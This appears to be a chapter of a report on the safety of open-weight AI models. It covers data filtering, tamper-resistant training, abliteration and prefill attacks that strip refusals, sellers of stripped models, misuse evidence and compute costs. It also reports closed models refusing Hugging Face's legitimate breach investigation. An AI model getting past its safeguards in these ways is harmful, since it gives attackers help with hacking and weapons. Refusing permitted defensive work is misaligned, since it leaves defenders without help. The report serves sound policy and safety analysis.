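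OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would make open models in general significantly more dangerous in biology, and decided that it would not. That answer depended partly on timing, because Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the study, and OpenAI cites their strong biology results as evidence that gpt-oss would add little.

If every developer relies on this argument and compares its model only with those already available, a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could lead to a very dangerous open model. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend also considering a model's absolute danger.

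A worst-case test also goes out of date, because the weights stay public while attackers get better data and tools. The researchers expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level. In cybersecurity, open models have already moved well past the 2025 results, as the government tests of Kimi K3 showed.

### Recovering a base model from gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss only as safety-tuned models. Within two weeks, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, published a version of the smaller one that behaved much like a base model. According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b* (2025), he reasoned that if most of what the model learned in pretraining was still in its weights, a small LoRA update trained on ordinary web text might bring back its old behaviour. The training took four days on eight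 high-end processors, which would probably cost a few thousand dollars.

Morris's model continued text instead of reasoning step by step, and it produced material the original would refuse, including instructions for building a weapon. It also reproduced word for word three of the six book excerpts he tried, so the later training had not erased everything the model had memorised.

Morris said he had recovered the base model's distribution, meaning the probabilities it gives to each possible next token, "with some error". Outsiders can't measure that error without the original base model. He did not claim to have recovered the original weights, and his version was most likely similar to the base model rather than identical to it. It could still solve reasoning problems in OpenAI's chat format, though less well than before, which suggests that it kept some of the later training.

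A safety-tuned model can be turned into an approximate base model, as well as into one with its safety training removed. Someone who wants an unfiltered model may not care whether it is the original base model or an approximation. Developers who publish only the finished version therefore get less protection than it might seem.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Morris's method and the removal of refusals both depend on knowledge already in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained some on ordinary pretraining data and others on data from which they had removed text about potentially dangerous biology.

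The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms such as "pathogen", from a list that a language model had compiled using 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of documents passed this check and stayed in the data. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then be used to select which of the rest to remove.

For the main part of pretraining, the team removed every document that failed the first check, 8.4% of the total, without using the classifier. For the last part, it compared the same strong filter, which removed 9.4% of documents at that stage, with a weaker one that used the classifier and removed about 5%. Filtering took around a day and a half on 80 high-end processors and used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

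The researchers measured the effect with the biology questions in WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge that FAR.AI's team had used on Llama. Always choosing the longest answer got 46% right, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone, and made a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on subjects other than biology did not drop.

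The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on those same 24,453 documents. Each attack lasted up to 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) and used about 300 million tokens. Other defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood the attacks better than models with the strongest existing defences in every comparison but one. The exception was an attack on the model's activations, measured on the multiple-choice version of the test.

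One of those existing defences was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations when a dangerous subject comes up. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid this defence, much as ordinary instruction data had weakened the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the same text taught them nothing about dangerous biology. A company that adapts a filtered model for its customers is therefore much less likely to make it dangerous by accident.

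### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, or roughly $100 to $200 of computing at rental prices. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, because an attacker who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands more. They expect data to be the main obstacle. Making WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000, and collecting truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise. That is plausible, but nobody in the study tried to collect such material. Much of the knowledge missing from the model is published science, so an attacker might be able to gather a useful part of it for less.

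An attacker may not need to train the model at all if they can put the missing information in the prompt. The researchers made 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers and gave the models each question with its summary. The filtered models did well because they could use facts from the summary that they hadn't learned in training. Adding circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use the supplied text, but no model withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

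O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the right text could also read it without the model. This limits the uplift from a filtered model but doesn't eliminate it, since the model might find papers that a beginner would miss, explain them and combine their results.

The team also tried teaching the models false biology, using documents that another model had rewritten to contain errors. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that even incorrect text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

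### Why filtering did less for gpt-oss

OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets by about half. To test whether this mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that did about as well on general tests but whose biology data had not been reduced this way. With refusals removed from both models, the two were about equally good at biology.

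Casper and colleagues take this as a case of ineffective filtering and suggest that success may depend on how the filtering is done. The amount of text removed is one likely reason the results differed. A model that sees half the usual text on a subject can still learn a lot about it, whereas O'Brien's team removed nearly everything its program could find.

The models also differed greatly in scale. Gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters as O'Brien's models and was trained on trillions of tokens, compared with 550 billion for theirs. O'Brien's team trained only until the unfiltered version could answer half of the original WMDP questions, and did not try to match the best models of its size. A larger model might learn more from the few relevant documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues treat the effect of scale as an open question, so the Deep Ignorance result, though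 promising for small models, is unproven for large ones like Kimi K3.

### Training weights to resist change

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help a developer that has already built its model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method for finished models, which they called TAR. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. The training program repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, measures how dangerous the result is, and adjusts the original weights so that the attack would achieve less. It looks for weights θ that minimise a sum:

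$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and 𝔼 for the average over different attacks. The first loss is large if the attacked model has become dangerous, and the second is large if the unattacked model has got worse at ordinary tasks. The two λs are fixed numbers that set how much each loss counts.

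The choice of the first loss made a big difference. Earlier researchers had tried to maximize the attacker's training errors, but when Tamirisa's team did this, the errors rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then fell again. For dangerous knowledge, the team instead trained the model to remain uncertain about the subject after an attack, which eventually worked throughout the simulated attacks.

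Tamirisa and colleagues tested their models against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of which had not been used in training, and reported that the models resisted hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with limited computing power, such as one who fine-tunes for 500 steps, and did not test attacks that work without fine-tuning.

O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. They left TAR out of their own comparison partly because of these results and partly because it was expensive and delicate to run.

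Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used two familiar attacks that require no fine-tuning: abliteration and supplying the start of a compliant reply. They tested TAR and a newer defence, SEAM, which is supposed to make a model's general abilities collapse if someone trains it for harm. According to their summary, the attacks raised success rates on protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

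Abliteration caused most of the loss of safety. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded on three tests before and after an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was abliterated. The last column gives the model's MMLU score before the edit.

| Defence | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% | 68.0% |
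| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% | 47.4% |

SEAM offered hardly any protection. TAR offered more, but the model with TAR scored about 20 points lower on MMLU than the ordinary model. Few developers would accept such a loss, and some of TAR's apparent resistance may come from damage to the model.

The percentages need some caution. The TAR model already complied with 29% of HarmBench requests before any attack, so "below 10%" isn't accurate for every case. Kuo and colleagues also counted a request as successful if any of up to 96 versions of the edit worked. When they chose one version in advance, the attack on SEAM succeeded 84% of the time on AdvBench but only 8% on HarmBench. They also report 33% in one place and 77% in another for what appears to be the same TAR test on HarmBench. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters.

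These problems affect the exact figures more than the conclusion. Both defences were designed to stop an attacker from teaching a model harmful behaviour, but a pretrained model already has much of the necessary knowledge, so the attacker only has to stop it from refusing.

Kuo and colleagues then added simulated abliteration to the training. On a Llama model, combining this with TAR reduced the success rate of abliteration from 99% with ordinary safety training to 67%, and that of fine-tuning from 77% to 43%. This combination gave the best overall protection against the two attacks, but the model still complied with a large share of harmful requests after either attack.

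### Matching the method to the harm

Filtering pretraining data looks most useful against harms that require rare and precise knowledge, such as making a biological weapon. A small part of the text contains most of that knowledge, so a developer can leave that part out without much damage to the model's other abilities. An attacker then has to supply the missing facts, which is harder than removing refusals.

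Filtering training data is much less useful against harms that need no special knowledge, such as harassment or fraudulent letters. Any model that can write a persuasive letter can write a fraudulent one. O'Brien and colleagues examined another group's models, which had been trained on data with harmful and toxic text removed, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that toxicity and a willingness to comply don't depend on precise facts, so a model can learn them without seeing particular documents.

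Hacking is a harder case because it relies heavily on general programming skill. Casper and colleagues say it remains unclear whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as offensive hacking is to defensive security. OpenAI's results suggest the connection is strong. Training gpt-oss on hacking challenges barely improved its hacking, since its main weaknesses were in planning and using tools. A developer that fixes those weaknesses to build a better programming assistant will probably also make the model better at hacking.

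Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro beat its predecessor at hacking despite the filtering, which is consistent with this. The evidence is indirect, but it suggests that filtering can slow the growth of hacking ability in open models without preventing it. Tamper-resistant training might in principle make up for this limitation, but so far it has not protected even refusals well enough.

For hacking, the most useful of these methods is probably worst-case testing before release, though it doesn't protect the weights. Its value depends on whether the developer would keep the model closed after a bad result. OpenAI got a reassuring result for gpt-oss, so that case doesn't show whether the company would have withheld the model after a bad one.

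## Stripped models as downloads and paid services

OpenAI kept its worst-case versions of gpt-oss private, but other people strip the refusals from open-weight models and publish the results. Someone who wants a stripped model can usually download one. Since at least August 2026, a company has also sold access to a large stripped model over the internet, so its users don't need the hardware to run one.

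### Counting models and downloads

WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, reported over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. It also cited researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, who found that abliterated models outnumbered those stripped by other methods.

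One reason for the growth is that free software now edits the models automatically. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times article from the same month, reports that journalists used one such program to remove the refusals of Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The edited model answered questions that the original had refused, but the journalists gave no refusal rate, so their test doesn't show how thorough the removal was.

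The program's maker told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 models since its release in 2025, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. His figures give an average of about 3,700 downloads per model, which is modest compared with the 3 million downloads a month of an official release such as gpt-oss-120b.

None of these numbers is a count of people. One person can upload the same stripped model in several compressed formats, each of which may get its own listing. Someone who tries five versions adds five downloads, and a server that fetches the file at every restart can add hundreds. The figures can also be too low, because a single download can be copied to any number of machines. They are even less useful for measuring harm, since they don't include what anyone asked the models.

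The labels are unreliable too. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted over 6,500 models in July with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". But a model called "uncensored" can still refuse harmful requests. Multiverse Computing announced two such models that month in *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026). The company had removed restrictions on certain topics, for the benefit of researchers and journalists, but kept the refusals of harmful requests. NPR and Stokel-Walker may also have counted different sets of labels, so their figures can't show how fast the number grew between May and July. The tenfold increase since 2024 is too large to be explained by these problems alone, though some of it presumably reflects the growth in open models generally.

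Much of the press coverage relies on one company, Alice, which sells AI security services. It ran tests with the Financial Times, and both articles quote its chief executive. In its own study, *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026), Alice reports abliterating six models and giving them 110 dangerous requests about subjects including weapons, malware and child exploitation. The edited models complied with 96% to 100% of the requests.

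Orr, Alice's technology chief, infers that the strength of a model's original safety training does not affect how well it resists abliteration. Six models are too few to establish that, and both Young and Hadetskyi and colleagues found large differences between models. A program that tries many versions of the edit may even out some of those differences. Alice also has a commercial interest in customers worrying about this, and its test measured whether the models answered, not whether the answers were correct.

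### GLM-5.3 as a paid service

The models that people strip have also become more capable. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as able to build complete cyberattacks by itself. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor that argues for restraint in releasing such models, but they cite CAISI, the US government's testing centre, which rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

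Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, the set of browser flaws on which Kimi K3 never managed a full attack. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April, succeeded in 56. After Anthropic abliterated GLM-5.3, its refusal rate fell to 6%. Stripping the model mainly saves an attacker some trouble, because its original safeguards were already easy to bypass. In Anthropic's tests, a deceptive prompt got past them 64% of the time, and supplying the start of the model's reasoning worked 92% of the time.

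Running a stripped GLM-5.3 is harder, because it needs an enormous amount of computing power to work at a useful speed, according to Tom's Hardware. For comparison, the Kimi K2.5 experiment needed several rented high-end processors and someone who knew how to set them up.

On 31 August, a Palo Alto start-up named after abliteration launched a version of GLM-5.3 with the refusals taken out. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026) reported the launch two days later. Customers can use the model through a web browser or connect their own programs to it, according to SC Media's summary of a TechCrunch report. They need no special hardware or knowledge of model weights.

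The company advertises the model for hacking and for testing other AI systems. It claims that removing the refusals leaves everything else unchanged. Nobody seems to have checked this independently. Fafuła's abliterated models became more optimistic about share prices, which is a reason to doubt the claim. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm, and they can't make images or video.

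TechCrunch got Abliteration's service to write code for stealing passwords from a browser and to help with growing a dangerous pathogen, according to Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*. Neither account reports whether the code ran or the biology was correct.

On 23 October the company added a cheaper model, based on one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and offered it to "product owners and defenders". Earlier that week, researchers had disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about seven in ten websites. Wright objected that attackers would want the new model as much as defenders would. He is very likely right, though he cites no attack that used it.

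### What a host can check

Nobody can supervise a model running on a private computer, but a company that hosts a stripped model could check who its customers are, scan their requests, keep records and close accounts. In this respect, its customers are more like users of Mythos 5 than like people who have downloaded Llama.

So far, this company has used few of these powers. According to SC Media's summary, it had not yet introduced robust identity checks, although it was working on ways to prevent violence. It offers a moderation layer whose rules customers set themselves. This helps a business that wants to build a polite product on the model, but it doesn't stop a customer who wants help with a crime.

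The company also promised not to retain inputs or outputs for its October model. Security firms have good reason to want this, since their requests may describe flaws their clients haven't repaired yet. The company could still scan requests as they arrive, but without records it would struggle to recognise an attack spread over many conversations and would have little to give the police afterwards. Anthropic began keeping Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days so that it could recognise such attacks.

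A host's refusal matters less for a small model, because a rejected customer can download a stripped copy and run it on a laptop. For a model the size of GLM-5.3, the customer would have to rent servers or find a less careful host, so checks by hosts could make a real difference for the largest models if most hosts carried them out. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor quoted by Gizmodo, instead expects a "grey market" of companies selling stripped versions of the same models.

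### Terrorism requests put to 27 models

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how terrorists use technology, reported a pilot test of 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. It graded nearly 2,500 responses to requests for help with terrorism. The testers made each request once, with no follow-up or jailbreak. Two models were stripped versions that outsiders had published, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

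The 27 ordinary models fully refused in only 57% of responses. In another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the content anyway. A search for typical refusal phrases could easily have counted these responses as refusals.

The models complied with 17% of requests when the user announced a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher, although the technical content was the same. These averages include the two stripped models. If every model received the same number of requests and the stripped ones complied whatever the purpose, they account for about 7 percentage points of each figure, and the other 25 models complied with roughly 11% and 38%.

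A terrorist who is willing to lie can therefore already get a fair amount from an ordinary model. With a stripped one, he doesn't have to lie or try again after a refusal. The difference is probably largest for subjects that developers have trained their models to recognise. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but they complied with around two-thirds of those about operational security and about planning and running operations with AI agents, so there are fewer refusals for stripping to remove in those areas.

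Unlike most tests of refusals, the pilot also tried to measure uplift. The testers ran web searches equivalent to each request, collected what a competent person would find in a similar time, and graded how much the model's answer added. About a third of all responses gave meaningful help beyond the search results. For the two stripped models, however, Tech Against Terrorism reported only how often they complied, which doesn't establish uplift because a weak model may comply without adding anything to a search.

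The pilot was small, covering 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had listed, and each model answered only about 90 requests on average. Two stripped models can't represent several thousand. The gap between them and the other models is much too wide to be chance, but their own results, 89% and 100%, may not reflect a real difference between the two.

### Documented misuse

Most of the documented harm from language models involves ordinary ones. NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots, with their safeguards in place, to plan mass violence. The group that Anthropic believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state attacked about 30 organisations with a standard commercial tool. Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of plots and attacks in which people got practical help from AI. By July it had more than 30 cases, linked to over 70 deaths. The cases involved at least 11 tools,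 but the totals don't separate stripped models from ordinary ones.

The record for stripped models is much thinner. NPR's examples are:

- several accounts on X whose owners said they had used abliterated models to make pornography
- a person in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bomb attack on a building in the United States
- a user of a cybercrime forum who wanted AI help with scam calls, and to whom another user recommended a removal program

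The first may be legal, depending on the content. The second is an unverified boast, and "uncensored" might mean a stripped model or just a permissive one. The third shows that criminals know about these tools, but not that anyone made a call. None of them establishes that a stripped model contributed to a completed attack or fraud.

Such crimes may still have happened without being detected. A closed model's developer has logs, and Anthropic itself discovered the attacks made with its tool. A stripped model on a laptop produces no logs for anyone else to read, so the police might learn of its use only if they seized the machine. Popular chatbots would also appear in more cases because far more people use them, even if stripped models were more dangerous per user. The evidence so far is a better basis for concern about stripped models than for any estimate of the harm they have done.

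Fasano and colleagues think states and others will likely use models like GLM-5.3 to cause real-world harm. This forecast is reasonable, since criminals already use weaker models and GLM-5.3 has few obstacles to misuse.

Samuel Hunter, NCITE's research director, worries less that abliterated models will give people instructions than that they will encourage them. He told NPR that in demonstrations, some of these models responded to a bomb plan with cheerful enthusiasm, which could push an isolated person further. There seems to be no study of how often this happens or what effect it has. The risk is plausible, because a refusal is also an objection to the plan. But ordinary chatbots can encourage people too, as the April 2025 version of GPT-4o did.

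### Legitimate uses

People also have lawful reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Hunter says police could use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks, and Alice's chief executive mentions catching criminals and cybersecurity research. The Palo Alto company's co-founder told TechCrunch that to move quickly, defenders need to imitate attackers. Some security firms agreed that such models were useful for testing defences, while others preferred to fine-tune existing models themselves.

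The best-known example, Hugging Face's investigation of its July breach, did not involve a stripped model. Fortune reported that the company's staff first tried closed models, including Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the requests contained large numbers of real attack commands, and that the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

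Hugging Face switched to the ordinary version of GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model. It used the model to work through more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Hugging Face ran the model on its own servers, so neither the attackers' data nor the passwords in it left the company.

The case shows that strict safeguards can obstruct urgent defensive work, and that it helps defenders to have a capable model they control themselves. It is weaker evidence for removing refusals, since GLM-5.2 did the work with whatever safety training it had. A defender using an open model with firmer refusals, such as gpt-oss, might have needed a stripped version.

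Supporters of open models emphasised the incident. Nvidia, which was founding an alliance to promote open models for security, argued that defenders must be able to inspect, adapt and run advanced AI themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that open access could equally favour attackers where attacking is much easier than defending. Which side benefits more probably depends on the kind of flaw and how fast the affected system's owner can repair it, and one successful investigation can't settle the question.

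### The argument about power

The maker of the removal program told NPR that a language model is a tool for finding and processing information, much like a search engine, and that criminals will use it as they use other tools. He mainly objects to a handful of companies deciding what everyone else may ask. He argues that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

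The first half of this claim has some support. Some employees at AI companies have access to helpful-only models, and in June 2026 one American official could decide which organisations could use Mythos 5. Meanwhile, many harmless biology questions from ordinary users of Fable 5 were diverted to a weaker model.

It is less clear that stripped models would correct the imbalance. The best closed models are still ahead of the open ones, and the companies that own them have the most computing power. Anyone can run a small stripped model, but a very large one is practical mainly for organisations with servers. Other people have to rent access from a company like the one in Palo Alto, so they depend on a different company, which can set its own limits or withdraw the service.

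The comparison with a search engine also fails for recent models, which can write an exploit, test it and try again until it works. The argument is strongest for controversial opinions, fiction and other requests where a refusal protects nobody in particular. It is weakest for hacking, where a few users could harm many people who never accepted the risk.

### What the platforms allow

Platforms could make stripped models harder to find, but their rules don't clearly forbid these models. GitHub, where the removal program is available, told the Financial Times that it bans material that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns. It permits code that someone could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps security researchers. A program that only edits a model's weights is further from an actual attack than much of the code GitHub already accepts.

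Hugging Face removed one model that someone had marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found in November that it had left many similar ones up, and questioned whether the platform was following its own content policy. George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, told him that abliterated models were "certainly problematic".

A rule against models made for harmful purposes is hard to apply to abliterated models. These are usually general assistants that no longer refuse requests, and their uploaders can describe them as research tools. If the platform judges models by their descriptions, an uploader can offer the same weights under a blander one. Banning every model with reduced refusals would also remove those that security firms and researchers use, and the platform would have to test thousands of files to enforce the ban.

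Google's Gemma models are among those people strip of their refusals. Google calls this practice, known as abliteration, a known challenge for all open models and says it evaluates its own models thoroughly before release. The program's maker says he removed the refusals from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He is also preparing ways to keep his program available in case the platforms start removing abliterated models.

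## Compute, model generation and access control compared

Models stripped of their safety training are easy to find, but using one also requires hardware or a willing host, and a host can cut off its customers. The table compares the main cases. Its hourly prices assume $3.60 per processor, the rate paid by the Kimi K2.5 experimenter, who rented five for $18 an hour.

| Case | Who holds the weights | Cost of removing refusals | Cost of running it | Who can revoke access |
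|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only models at Anthropic and OpenAI | The developer | Unpublished | Borne by the developer | The developer |
| Claude Mythos 5, GPT-6 Astra | The developer | Customers can't do it | Charged by use | The developer, and for Mythos 5 in June 2026 the US government |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | Under $0.20 to about $50 | Charged by use | OpenAI |
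| LLaMA, a base model | Anyone, since the 2023 leak | Nothing to remove; under $600 for a simple assistant | One large card for the biggest size | Nobody |
| Llama 3 70B | Anyone | Under $2.50 with existing data | One large card, about $3.60 an hour | Nobody |
| gpt-oss-120b | Anyone | No separate figure | One large card, about $3.60 an hour | Nobody |
| Kimi K2.5 | Anyone | Under $500, at second hand | Five larger cards, $18 an hour | Nobody |
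| Kimi K3 | Anyone | No reliable figure | 20 to 24 large cards, $72 to $86 an hour | Nobody |
| Stripped GLM-5.3 sold online | Anyone has the original; the seller has its own version | Borne by the seller | Charged by use | The seller, for its own customers |

"Nobody" refers to copies that people have already downloaded and run themselves. Removing safety training is cheap wherever a price is available, including on OpenAI's own servers. The cost of running the model varies much more between cases.

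### Training, removal and running

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a fifth more than gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI reported 2.1 million processor-hours for gpt-oss-120b. If the processors used for K2.5 were about as efficient, training it took around 2.5 million processor-hours, which would cost $9 million at $3.60 an hour. This figure excludes the cost of staff, data and failed experiments.

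Removing K2.5's refusals reportedly cost less than a ten-thousandth of that. But running the model on five processors, at a combined $18 an hour, costs another $500 in 28 hours and about $13,000 in a month. For anyone who uses the model heavily, removal soon becomes a small part of the total cost.

An experiment in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, gives some idea of what heavy use costs. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the repaired browser reaches users. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 per attack, about twice the cost of stripping K2.5 of its safety training.

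### Fitting a model into memory

To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to fit in the memory of the graphics cards. The space they need is easy to calculate:

$$\text{memory in bytes} = \text{parameters} \times \frac{\text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter needs 35 GB. It fits on one 80 GB data-centre card, with room left for the text of the conversation.

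Kimi K3 needs far more. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (Callahan, 2026) puts the download at about 1.56 TB, but the article appears to be machine-written, so the figure needs checking. Moonshot AI's official page for the model, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and a 4-bit format but no file size. At four bits each, the parameters take up 1.4 TB. The format also stores an 8-bit scaling number for every 32 parameters, which brings the total to about 1.49 TB. Parts of the model stored at higher precision could account for the rest, so 1.56 TB is believable.

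The weights take up 1,560 GB, so holding them requires at least twenty 80 GB cards. Running the model takes some additional memory, and servers usually hold eight cards each, so a realistic set-up has three servers with 24 cards in total.

| | 70 billion parameters, 4 bits | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 35 GB | About 1,560 GB |
| 80 GB cards | 1 | 20 at least, 24 in practice |
| Rent per hour | $3.60 | $72 to $86 |
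| Rent per month, running continuously | About $2,600 | About $53,000 to $63,000 |

These rent estimates may be too high, because the K2.5 experimenter's cards must have had more than 80 GB each to hold a trillion parameters across five of them, and smaller cards usually cost less. Fewer cards are also needed as their memory grows. The K3 page lists a Dell server with Nvidia's newer B300 cards as compatible. Eight of those cards have about 2.3 TB of memory in total, enough to hold the whole model in one machine, though few individuals could buy one.

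### How hosting spreads the cost

K3 takes up about 45 times as much memory as the 70-billion-parameter model. But because it is a mixture of experts, it uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, so it does about one and a half times as much calculation per token. Someone who rents 24 cards for their own chats with K3 pays for hardware that is idle most of the time. A host can keep the same cards busy by answering many people at once and charging each by the token.

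The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates what a simulated attack on a company network would cost if the model used 100 million tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, the attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. For $46, a customer could rent the 24 cards for about half an hour. AISI used other hosts for the open models, so its actual bills may have been different.

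Open weights also let any company with servers sell the same model. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* argues that competition among these companies pushes prices towards the cost of computing. A company selling models with their safety training removed can charge more if it has few rivals.

The hardware is therefore a bigger barrier to private use of the largest stripped models than to use in general. A criminal who can't afford 24 cards can still pay for tokens, but someone else's servers then process the requests.

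### How far open models trail

Researchers measure how far an open model lags behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, in November 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the average lag since January was four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

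Epoch's range of plausible scores for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which is wider than the 8-point gap, so the average is more reliable than a comparison between any two models.

In July 2026, AISI put the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it had fewer of these simulations and because a model can fail them through poor planning as well as poor hacking.

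AISI also cautioned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The evidence since then is mixed. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 nearly equalled Mythos Preview on ExploitBench four months after Mythos Preview came out. Across Epoch's wider set of cyber tests, however, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six or seven months before its August release, which predate Mythos Preview.

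### Why a lag only delays access

Suppose a closed model gains some fixed capability, such as breaking into a small company's network without help. The date on which people can download an unfiltered model with the same capability is roughly:

$$t_{\text{unfiltered}} = t_{\text{closed}} + L + r$$

Here *L* is the lag between closed and open models, and *r* is the time it takes to remove a model's refusals. The lag is several months, while removal took about ten hours for K2.5 and less than three weeks for the first good version of Llama 3 without refusals. Making refusals harder to remove would increase *r*, but it would hardly change the date unless removal took months.

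Open models can stay four months behind closed models forever and still reach every capability that closed models have today, because closed models keep improving. Older capabilities also come to take less computing. By Epoch AI's estimates, K2.5 took less than a third of the computing that GPT-4 did three years earlier, and scored 22 points higher. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If that still holds, people with servers and hosts get a capability first, and people with a good home computer get it some months later, when no host can check them.

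A capability might never reach open models if developers stopped publishing their strongest models, or if they managed to keep the necessary knowledge out of the training data. Most of the strongest open models come from a few Chinese companies, so a change of policy in China could make open models lag considerably further behind closed ones.

The delay is worth having if people use it. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can repair flaws before attackers have similar tools. Four months is long enough to fix many known flaws, so Uren (2026) went too far in arguing in June that progress in open models had made the debate over access to Mythos moot. But it isn't long enough to replace old equipment in a hospital, and nothing like a software update exists to protect people from a biological weapon.

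### Distillation

A closed model's abilities can also spread while its weights stay with the developer. In an early case of this kind of distillation, a Stanford team trained Alpaca on an OpenAI model's answers.

US officials believe that Chinese developers now do this on a much larger scale. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his office regards Chinese distillation as intellectual-property theft. But Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* points out that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi's ability comes from distillation rather than its developers' own work.

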